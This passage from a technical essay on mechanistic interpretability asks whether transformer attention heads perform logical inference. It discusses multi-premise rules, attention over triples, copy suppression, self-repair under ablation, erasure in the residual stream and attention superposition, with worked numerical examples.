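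However, a conclusion can still be recoverable when its weight is small. Suppose the irrelevant values are as long as the matching one but point in random directions, so they partly cancel. The sum of $n$ such vectors is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as one of them. With 1,000 irrelevant clauses, the matching value then contributes about 1.7 times as much to the output as all the others combined, even though its weight is only 0.05. Layer normalisation could help later layers detect it. But if the irrelevant values share a direction, as those for the names of 1,000 cities probably would, they add up and outweigh the matching value.

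### When a rule has several premises

Dot products add up partial matches. Suppose a query has a 1 for every known fact and a rule's key has a 1 for every premise. If only A is known, the rules A → D and A ∧ B → C both score 1, although the second also requires B.

A single head can correct this if it penalises missing premises. We append 1 to the query and minus the rule's number of premises to its key. The dot product is then minus the number of missing premises. We then multiply all scores by 20 and add a sink that scores −10.

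| Key | Plain score | Adjusted score | Weight | Weight if A → D is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → D | 1 | 0 | over 0.9999 | – |
| A and B → C | 1 | −20 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| Sink | – | −10 | under 0.0001 | over 0.9999 |

Without the sink, "A and B → C" would be the only key left in the last column and would get all the weight even though a premise is missing. With the penalty and the sink, the head applies rules with any number of premises almost exactly, except that applicable rules still share the weight. This works only if one query lists all the known facts and one key lists all of a rule's premises. Facts are usually scattered through a text, so earlier layers would have to gather them first.

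### Premises at different positions

An attention score compares the current position with only one other. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies the consequences using two versions of a task on a list of $N$ numbers. In the pair version, the model must decide for each number whether adding another number from the list gives a multiple of $M$. If $M$ is 10, for example, 3 can be paired with 7. In the triple version, the model must decide whether adding two other numbers from the list gives a multiple of $M$, so 3 can be grouped with 5 and 2.

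One head can solve the pair version with queries and keys of only three entries. Its score is proportional to $\cos(2\pi(x_i + x_j)/M)$, which is highest exactly when $x_i + x_j$ is a multiple of $M$. Numbers without a partner attend to an added blank token.

No single layer can solve the triple version efficiently. Sanford and colleagues proved that the product of the number of heads, the size of the keys and the number of bits per entry must grow almost in proportion to $N$. Suppose the current number is 3, and the first half of the list contains the 5 and the second half the 2. A head adds up the contributions of each half and divides by the total weight. The contribution of the 5 depends only on the 3 and the 5, so it is the same whether or not the second half contains a 2. The layer therefore has to detect the combination from a few sums, which can't record all the numbers each half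 might contain.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit even for one-layer transformers with infinite numerical precision. To solve the triple version, such a transformer still needs larger vectors, more heads or a larger feed-forward block as the list gets longer.

Another of their tasks is closer to logic. The model gets a table of which researchers have written papers together and must work out which of them have a common co-author. In effect, it must apply the rule "if X has written with Z, and Z has written with Y, then X and Y have a common co-author", where Z can be anyone. A small one-layer transformer can't do this, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues see no way to do it with any fixed number of layers.

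Despite these results, a single layer can combine premises from two positions if a rule always concerns the same two statements. One or two heads can read both statements, and the feed-forward block can check that both hold. The difficulty arises when any two of many positions might supply the premises.

Sanford and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that deeper transformers can't solve the triple version efficiently either. They also show that hints make the problem much easier. For example, if the two other numbers are always adjacent, the first layer can add each neighbouring pair and the second can find a match. They suspect that language usually provides such hints, because a model can link a verb to its subject first and then add the object.

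### Attention over triples

A head could also score pairs of positions directly. Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2019), in *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, introduced a head of this kind, named after the mathematical term for a triangle, the 2-simplex. It compares each query with two keys at once. In a later and simpler form, the formulas are

$$S_{ijm} = \frac{\exp(\langle q_i, k_j, k'_m \rangle / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{a,b} \exp(\langle q_i, k_a, k'_b \rangle / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j,m} S_{ijm}\,(v_j \odot v'_m)$$

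where $\langle q, k, k' \rangle$ multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The head multiplies the two values as well. If their entries are 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "and", whereas an ordinary head would return the average. Clift and colleagues trace the idea of treating "and" as multiplication back to the logician George Boole.

When the vectors' entries are all 0 or 1, the simpler score is positive only if all three vectors have a 1 in the same position. For vectors of given lengths, the original score reached its maximum whenever the three lay in one plane, including when the query equaled the first key and the second key was at right angles to both. A pair could therefore get the top score with one of its two premises unmatched.

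Clift and colleagues tested their design on a puzzle in which an agent collects coloured keys to open boxes. Each key works only once, and the final box needs two, so winning amounts to proving a conclusion from two joint premises in linear logic. Some puzzles also contain a box that, if opened, wastes a key and makes the puzzle unsolvable. In four training runs of each design, the agent with attention over triples did clearly better than the one with ordinary attention. The better agent clearly used the new heads, but Clift and colleagues couldn't match its attention to a logically correct strategy and left open whether it reasons logically.

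Scoring every pair for every query takes time proportional to the cube of the text's length. Clift and colleagues avoided this by using ordinary attention to copy information into a small set of extra positions, then scoring only pairs of those positions. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, revived the idea for language models by limiting each query to windows of 512 positions for one key and 32 for the other. They used such heads in every fourth layer.

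They also proved that a single head over triples can solve Sanford and colleagues' triple version with vectors of only seven entries, though this head uses a slightly different score. A blank pair, with a value of 0, scores as high as a real match, whose value is 1. The output is 0 without a match, ½ with one and ⅔ with two, so a threshold just below ½ detects any number of matches. Competition for attention doesn't affect the answer here because the head only has to detect whether a match exists.

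The gains in language models were small. With 1 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token), loss on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding was about the same as with ordinary attention or slightly higher. With 3.5 billion, it was 0.5% to 2.3% lower. Roy and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows faster with size, but they compared only three sizes. They also overstate the theoretical case when they cite Sanford and colleagues as showing that ordinary attention needs exponentially many layers for triple matching, because the theorem covers only one layer.

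More recent methods need less computation. Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, approximate the sum over one of the two keys, so that the time grows with the square of the text's length and both keys can come from anywhere earlier in the text. In a model without softmax attention, this lowered validation loss from 2.35 to 2.32. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' Strassen attention adds up three ordinary dot products, one for each pair of vectors in the triple. A single layer can solve the triple version and the co-author task in less than cubic time.

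### When conclusions become premises

A head computes its query before it retrieves anything, so the result can't change the query. To chain two rules, the model needs either another layer or another token.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved this. The text lists the values of two functions, $g$ and $h$, for the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model must find $h(g(x))$, which amounts to applying the rules $x \to g(x)$ and $g(x) \to h(g(x))$. In a one-layer transformer, the weights on the values of $h$ can depend on $x$ but not on $g(x)$. The layer must therefore summarise the whole list for $h$ in a few sums that would have to give the right answer for every possible $g(x)$. A small network can't do that even with infinite precision, but two layers can solve the task, since the first can find $g(x)$ and the second can use it as a query.

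Strassen attention can apply both rules in one layer because it can match a position holding the value of $g$ at $x$ with one holding the value of $h$ at that number. According to *Poly-attention* (2026), one layer still needs almost $n$ heads to apply three functions in a row. The paper describes more general heads that can handle longer chains, but a proof can have any number of steps.

The tree-climbing model that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed in 2024 had six layers, enough to climb only five levels, but a path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 links. According to Maltoni and Ferrara's summary, for deeper trees the model followed several paths in parallel and then merged them. Joining a path from the goal up to some node with a path from that node to the root completes the route. Saparov and colleagues' path-merging models use a similar shortcut.

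Merging two one-premise rules gives another one-premise rule, but merging rules with more premises gives a longer rule. For example, merging "D and E → A" with "A and B → C" gives "D and E and B → C". The number of such combinations can grow exponentially.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* tested the difference. Its models saw random sets of facts and rules and had to say at once whether a statement followed. To discourage shortcuts, the training data included pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. These are the results for proofs that take five rounds of forward chaining, where guessing would give 50%:

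| Layers | Accuracy with one premise per rule | Accuracy with three premises per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% |

The study also used a simple probe to find the layer at which the answer could first be read. With one premise per rule, the answer appeared after roughly $\log_2 \delta$ layers, where $\delta$ is now the number of rounds. This is consistent with merging, which can double the length of a chain in each layer. With three premises per rule, the answer appeared only after about $\delta$ layers, as expected if each layer carries out one round of forward chaining. This evidence is indirect because the probe doesn't show how the model found the answer.

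On problems with a more layered structure, the eight-layer models did much worse, and the one in the table was right 62% of the time when a proof took six rounds. With 128 layers, models that answered directly did about as well as when they wrote out their steps, at least for proofs of up to six rounds, the longest in training. It's unclear why they needed so many layers, since plain forward chaining should need only about one per round. The paper suggests the models may mix forward chaining with merging.

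### What depth and written steps add

These limits apply to one head or one layer, but a language model has many of both. A second layer can use what the first retrieved, and other heads can collect the premises. Feed-forward blocks can supply thresholds and check that two conditions both hold, as they do in several of the constructed networks. It is less certain whether trained models use them this way. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, models without feed-forward blocks did about as well as models with them, except for a model that applied the same layer eight times, which did better with a feed-forward block.

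Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, even a deep transformer cannot solve every Horn-clause problem in a single pass if its number of layers is fixed. Writing out the steps avoids this limit because each conclusion becomes part of the input for the next pass, as in Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model. In the Horn-clause study, writing out the reasoning also continued to work better than answering immediately on proofs longer than those in training.

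Written steps help only if they come in a useful order. Maltoni and Ferrara also trained a six-layer model to write the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. To choose the right branch at the first fork, the model must compute much of the path before writing it. They think training on the full path helped mainly as a kind of curriculum, with the model learning simpler cases before harder ones.

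Writing out the steps also makes the text longer, so each head has more keys to search. If the text doubles in length and the new keys score no higher than the irrelevant ones already there, a matching key needs a score about 0.7 higher to keep the same weight.

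## Many heads writing to one residual stream

Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and Tarau's research programme describes them as interacting proof steps that run in parallel. The heads in a layer do run in parallel, since they all read the same residual stream and none receives another's output. They can interact only through later layers, which read the sum of everything written so far. *Beyond Parallelism* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) describes each head as a graph of information flow, with all the graphs leading into one shared final state, and suggests that such graphs may do more together than separately. In a proof, however, steps interact by supplying premises to one another, and adding the heads' output vectors doesn't guarantee that kind of interaction.

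### Three up, two down

Suppose we ask a model where Anna lives. In the last layer, one head raises the score of "Rome" by 3 and another lowers it by 2. We can't tell from these two effects alone which conclusion the model derived.

Together, the two heads raise the logit of "Rome" by 1, which multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. A single head that added 1 would have the same effect, as would one head that added 10 and another that subtracted 9. If we instead read one head as deriving "Anna lives in Rome" and the other as deriving "Anna doesn't live in Rome", their conclusions would contradict each other, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. Definite clauses can't express the negative statement.

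We could instead treat the two numbers as evidence, with one head multiplying the odds by about 20 and the other by about 0.14, much as Coppola's construction combines probabilities. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but it treats each head's output as evidence for or against a conclusion rather than as a step in deriving it.

A head can raise a token's score and still make that token less likely, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. For example, a head that adds 3 to the score for "Rome" and 4 to every other token's score makes "Rome" less likely. Researchers therefore measure a token's score relative to the average score or to the score of a rival token.

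### Paths through two layers

Something closer to a set of derivations appears when we multiply out the layers. Take a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks, ignore layer normalisation, and hold every attention pattern fixed. Each head is then a linear operation on the stream. Let $E$ be the embedding, $U$ the unembedding, $a$ a head in the first layer and $b$ a head in the second. The token scores are

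$$U\Big(1 + \sum_b b\Big)\Big(1 + \sum_a a\Big)E = UE + \sum_a U a E + \sum_b U b E + \sum_{a,b} U b\, a\, E$$

With two layers of $H$ heads each, there is one direct path from embedding to unembedding, $2H$ paths through a single head, and $H^2$ paths through a head in each layer. For 12 heads per layer, that makes 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. Twelve such layers would have $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion.

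The model multiplies along each path and adds the results, as weighted deduction does when it totals all the proofs of a conclusion. The tokens correspond to facts, each head on a path to a one-premise rule, and the score of the next token to the conclusion. But a path can contribute negatively, which a proof cannot, and no path combines two premises.

The expansion also depends on the attention patterns being fixed. In a running model, first-layer heads change the queries and keys of second-layer heads. A second-layer attention score is a product of two sums, one for the query and one for the key, each with $1 + H$ terms. With 12 heads, each score expands into 169 terms, and softmax then exponentiates their sum.

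For example, suppose a second-layer head can attend to two positions. The value at one raises "Rome" by 2, and the value at the other has no effect. Both keys would score 1, but a first-layer head adds 3 to the score of the useful one. The second-layer head then gives that position 95% of its attention and raises "Rome" by 1.9. Without the first-layer head, it would split its attention evenly and raise "Rome" by 1. If the first-layer head affects nothing else, every path through it contributes zero to "Rome", although nearly half of the increase depends on it.

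Induction heads work in this way, because an earlier head supplies part of the key that the induction head matches. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads usually matter little in small two-layer models. So the interaction that most resembles supplying a premise occurs in the attention patterns, which the sum over paths holds fixed.

### Facts recalled by addition

Trained models do combine partial contributions by adding them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They multiplied each component's output by the unembedding to measure its direct effect on the token scores, a method called direct logit attribution. They also divided each head's effect among the tokens it attended to. This revealed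 four mechanisms:

- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" or "Rome".
- **Relation heads** attend to "country" and promote many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and add the two kinds of contribution.
- **Feed-forward blocks** promote many answers that fit the relation.

Chughtai and colleagues classified a head as a subject head if its average effect through the subject tokens was more than ten times its effect through the relation tokens, and as a relation head if the ratio was reversed.

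A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the sum works better than its parts:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With either head alone, "Italy" would tie with a wrong answer at 47% each after a softmax over these three tokens. With both heads, "Italy" gets 79%.

The sum approximates the Horn clause "the subject is the Colosseum and the question is about a country → Italy", but no head applies that clause. "Rome" and "Spain" each satisfy one condition, so their scores rise too, and Chughtai and colleagues found many such wrong answers among the model's highest-scoring tokens. The approximation also depends on the sizes of the contributions. If the relation head raised the score of "Spain" by 5, "Spain" would win, even though nothing about the Colosseum had changed.

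Subject heads also promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still substantially promotes "basketball". Patching the most important relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that they hardly depend on the subject, though preliminary results suggest more dependence in larger models. The prompts were handwritten, and Chughtai and colleagues kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, so the study describes successful recall better than failure.

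Subject and relation heads can contribute without using each other's outputs, unlike the heads that Hong and colleagues found for rules stated in a prompt.

### Heads that lower a likely answer

The "minus 2" in the opening example also has a counterpart in trained models. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies L10H7, a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers (layers are numbered from zero). After "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the score of "love" as the next token. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that score, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

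The head's weights support this description. When McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, the matching token had the highest attention score for 95.7% of the vocabulary. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 84.7% of cases. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text remained.

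This is an unusually well-tested weight rule, roughly "if the model is about to predict T, and T appeared earlier, lower T". The first condition depends on the model's provisional prediction, so the head responds to what earlier layers have written to the stream as well as to the text. It can also oppose a correct answer. In one test sentence, John and Mary go to a store, and the sentence ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right continuation is "John". Three heads copy that name to the output, while L10H7 and a similar head lower its score. This probably improves calibration, since copying is often overconfident, but no step in a valid proof serves to make the conclusion less certain.

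A head can suppress the output of a copying head in the same layer, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found in small models that sort lists. The suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output as input, so it can't be responding to an error in it. Instead, it makes small adjustments to the dominant head's result.

### What removing a head measures

If a head performs a necessary proof step, removing it should remove the conclusion. Circuit researchers widely use this test, called ablation. But suppose the head that lowers the score of "Rome" by 2 does so only because the copying head has raised it by 3. Removing the copying head would then also remove the suppression, so the score would fall by 1 instead of 3. If a third head responded by adding 1, the score would not change at all.

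In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in a language model recalling facts. When they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. They also found that late feed-forward blocks lowered the score of the most likely token. Both effects occurred even without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the self-repair.

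For the sentence about John and Mary, McDougall and colleagues removed the three copying heads and measured how each later head's contribution changed. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair among these heads. Other heads, which had contributed little, began to promote the right name. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* summarises the bookkeeping with a measure from earlier work by Rushing and Nanda:

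$$\text{change in score} \approx -\,\text{direct effect of the removed head} + \text{self-repair}$$

In the "Rome" example, this gives −1 = −3 + 2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also reports that self-repair around one head grew steadily as training on the task continued, until its behaviour changed abruptly. A head can therefore look less necessary after more training even if its output stays the same.

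The term "self-repair" suggests that dormant components switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of them were active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and used pairs of prompts that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons in the feed-forward blocks carried over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of this signal, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

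$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. It opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less when the signal weakens. The suppressing head in our example has $\gamma = -2$ and no contribution of its own. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on sentences like the one about John and Mary followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

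Their account also explains why ablation can do more than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 4. For the true statement, setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, which reverses the signal at four times its normal strength. For the false statement, it corresponds to $\lambda = 4$, which amplifies the signal fourfold, so the same ablation is a different test for each prompt.

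Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, and their straight line holds only between full strength and full reversal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that suppression and backup have different causes. When the study removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup grew while suppression fell almost to zero. The study then kept the retrieval heads but blocked their output from reaching selected later heads. Suppression weakened again, but the backup heads hardly changed, so backup must depend on more than the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads.

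The proof reading can accommodate redundancy, because if C has two independent proofs, it remains provable when one of them loses a premise. But ablating a head changes what the remaining heads do, whereas removing one proof leaves the other unchanged. A head may therefore have contributed even if ablating it has no effect, and a large effect doesn't show that the head supplied a premise.

### Erasing earlier results

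Forward chaining keeps every fact it derives, but the residual stream may not. Although components only add to the stream, a component can cancel an earlier result by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this and suggested that it happens because space in the stream is scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

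Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ remained in a later stream vector $a$ with the ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is still fully present along its own direction and 0 if it has gone. For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the output. When Janiak and colleagues hid the early head's output from the values of these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The erasure therefore depended on reading what the early head had written.

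Erasure can mislead anyone who treats each head's direct effect as a vote for a conclusion. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution indicates that the early head promotes "bottom" over "top". But the researchers got the same result when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so its apparent support for "bottom" did not depend on the prompt. Later heads largely cancelled that support. The study shows that this problem can occur, but it covers only one head in one small model, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

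In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's total contribution partly opposed that of the layer just before it, especially in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Non-adjacent layers did not oppose each other this way. The pattern was absent early in training and grew during pretraining.

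To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. That layer also tended to cancel some of the strongest components of the earlier layer's output completely and to strengthen others by about half.

Feed-forward blocks produced most of this opposition, while attention outputs in different layers tended to point in similar directions. The effect was missing from the GPT-2 models, where McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, so the two findings probably describe different mechanisms.

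We can't tell from a negative vector alone why a component wrote it, which is a problem for a logical reading. The component could be retracting a mistaken result or clearing away a correct one that later layers no longer need. A proof has to distinguish these cases, because only a retraction changes which statements are accepted as true.

### Rules spread over several heads

A rule may also have no single head to itself. The "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" bug arises because a head must write the same thing whenever it attends to "keep". One head per idiom would solve the problem, but two heads can handle three idioms. Suppose full attention from head 1 raises "mind" by 4 and "track" by 3, and full attention from head 2 raises "bay" by 4 and "track" by 3:

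| Text so far | Attention to "keep" (head 1, head 2) | Boost to "mind" | Boost to "bay" | Boost to "track" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| keep … at | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| keep … on | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Together, the two heads complete all three idioms correctly, although neither ranks "track" first on its own. The rule "keep and on → track" comes from their combined output, so someone who examined the heads separately would not find it.

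This arrangement is called attention superposition. To test it, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly defined several attention features that would each need one head, then trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce them, as described in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The result resembled the way networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* reports that Jermyn and colleagues later found a simpler explanation for an earlier toy model. One head made a prediction, and a second cancelled it unless a particular source token was present. Because each head had a clear function, they no longer considered the model a good example of superposition. The model still shows that a rule with an exception can need two heads, one for the default and one for the cancellation.

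It may be possible to separate such rules again. *Gated Attention Blocks* reports training a replacement attention layer to match the original's behaviour, with a penalty for using many gates. On toy data, each rule ended up in one replacement head. There is less evidence from large models. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe trying several approaches and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. A single head can also hold several unrelated rules, as does the head that handles years in the work of Luger and colleagues.

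### Correct answers from uninformative attention

Even when a task has an obvious algorithm, a head's attention may not show it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies bracket matching, where, for example, the only closing bracket allowed after "[" is "]". An easily interpreted network would attend to the last unmatched open bracket, like a program that keeps open brackets on a stack.

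Uniform attention can work too. Suppose "(" contributes a vector $u$ and its partner ")" contributes $-u$. In the average over "[", "(" and ")", the round brackets cancel and only the square bracket's contribution remains. A feed-forward block can use this remainder to determine what may come next. The attention pattern would give all three brackets equal weight and show no sign of matching.

Wen and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer transformers whose first layer encodes only each bracket's type and depth. Under some further assumptions, such a network can predict perfectly at every length if and only if it meets a balance condition, which requires that for any matched pair, the ratio of the attention weights on the two brackets is the same from every closing bracket. Uniform attention meets this condition because the ratio is always 1, but so do many patterns that look almost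 random.

Training doesn't reliably produce the readable solution. Models with at least 97% accuracy typically lacked the stack-like pattern, and different runs produced very different patterns. Adding a penalty for violating the balance condition helped models handle longer strings, so the condition was more useful than how the attention maps looked.

These results concern a formal language and small networks, and Wen and colleagues say the findings don't contradict circuit studies. They criticize interpretations based on a single head or weight matrix.

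### Circuits as the unit of inference

A defender of the logical reading can accept all this and reply that the unit of inference is a circuit, a group of components that together produce a behaviour, rather than a single head. The heads that Hong and colleagues studied fit this view, because some find a rule and others determine whether its premise is true. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, also finds the strongest evidence for circuit analysis in well-defined behaviours. These include induction and the sentence about John and Mary, where some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and others copy the remaining one.

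The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means abandoning much of Tarau's proposal. If a circuit performs the inference, a key and value in one head need not form an implication, and a row of one attention matrix need not list premises. The logical description must assign statements to several components and explain how their outputs combine. It must also include feed-forward blocks, suppressive heads and components that erase earlier results, because leaving them out changes the conclusion or how strongly the model favours it.

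The boundary of a circuit also depends on what researchers measure. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the original study of the John and Mary task compared the scores of the two names. Anything that makes names likely in general raises both scores and cancels out in the comparison. The resulting circuit explains why the model chooses "John" over "Mary" but not why it chooses a name at all, so a proof of the full prediction would need that as a further premise.

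Circuits, like individual heads, work by addition rather than deduction. The circuit for factual recall reaches "Italy" by accumulating support, some of it from heads that would have added the same support if the question were different. To call a circuit an inference, we would need to show that it follows a stated rule at every stage, as Palumbo and colleagues' conditions require. The review also warns of a large gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small and explaining reasoning in the largest models.

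### Roles and fillers, proposals and rejections

Other accounts take mixed contributions as their starting point instead of treating them as flaws in a proof. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) compares transformers to vector symbolic architectures, which store structured information in fixed-length vectors. These architectures bind each role, such as "home", to a filler, such as "Rome", add several bound pairs together, and use a role to recover its filler from the sum.

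A small example uses multiplication entry by entry as the binding operation:

- "home" is (1, −1, 1, −1) and "Rome" is (1, 1, −1, −1), so the bound pair is (1, −1, −1, 1).
- "instrument" is (1, −1, −1, 1) and "cello" is (1, 1, 1, −1), so the bound pair is (1, −1, −1, −1).
- The sum of the two pairs is (2, −2, −2, 0).

Multiplying the sum by "home" gives (2, 2, −2, 0). The dot product of this result with "Rome" is 6 and with "cello" is 2, so a search for the closest filler returns "Rome" even though the match is inexact. Such interference does less harm in vectors with more entries, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

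In Dhayalkar's comparison, keys are roles, values are fillers, and attention recovers the filler whose role matches the query. The residual stream holds the sum. The comparison works best when keys are nearly at right angles, attention concentrates on few positions and normalisation keeps vectors at similar lengths. It fails when roles overlap, attention is spread out or one head serves several functions. Dhayalkar offers these failures as an explanation for errors such as confusing two variables.

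This account fits retrieval better than implication does. A pair such as "home: Rome" needs no premise or truth value, and it can be stored next to "instrument: cello" without conflict. But ordinary attention doesn't strictly bind the role to the filler, because it keeps the key and value as separate vectors and outputs the filler without the role. If two heads retrieve Anna's home and her birthplace, later layers can tell which city is which only if the heads' output matrices mark them differently. Dhayalkar presents a conceptual synthesis and proposes ways to measure how closely a model fits it, but the account still needs experimental support.

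Patrawala and colleagues suggest instead that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the last part of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates for the size of the full number, and the next layer, with more context, would remove the first two. This explains opposition between layers, which the role-filler account leaves largely unexplained. It also means that the contents of the stream are provisional, unlike the established premises of a proof.

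The scaling experiments support part of this picture, since they show that a layer responds to the previous one by cancelling some directions and strengthening others. They don't show that the cancelled directions represent unsuitable candidates, and Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test the propose-and-reject hypothesis. A direct test would identify the three candidates in the example, change the preceding digits so that "thousand" became correct, and check whether the next layer kept "thousand" and removed "million".
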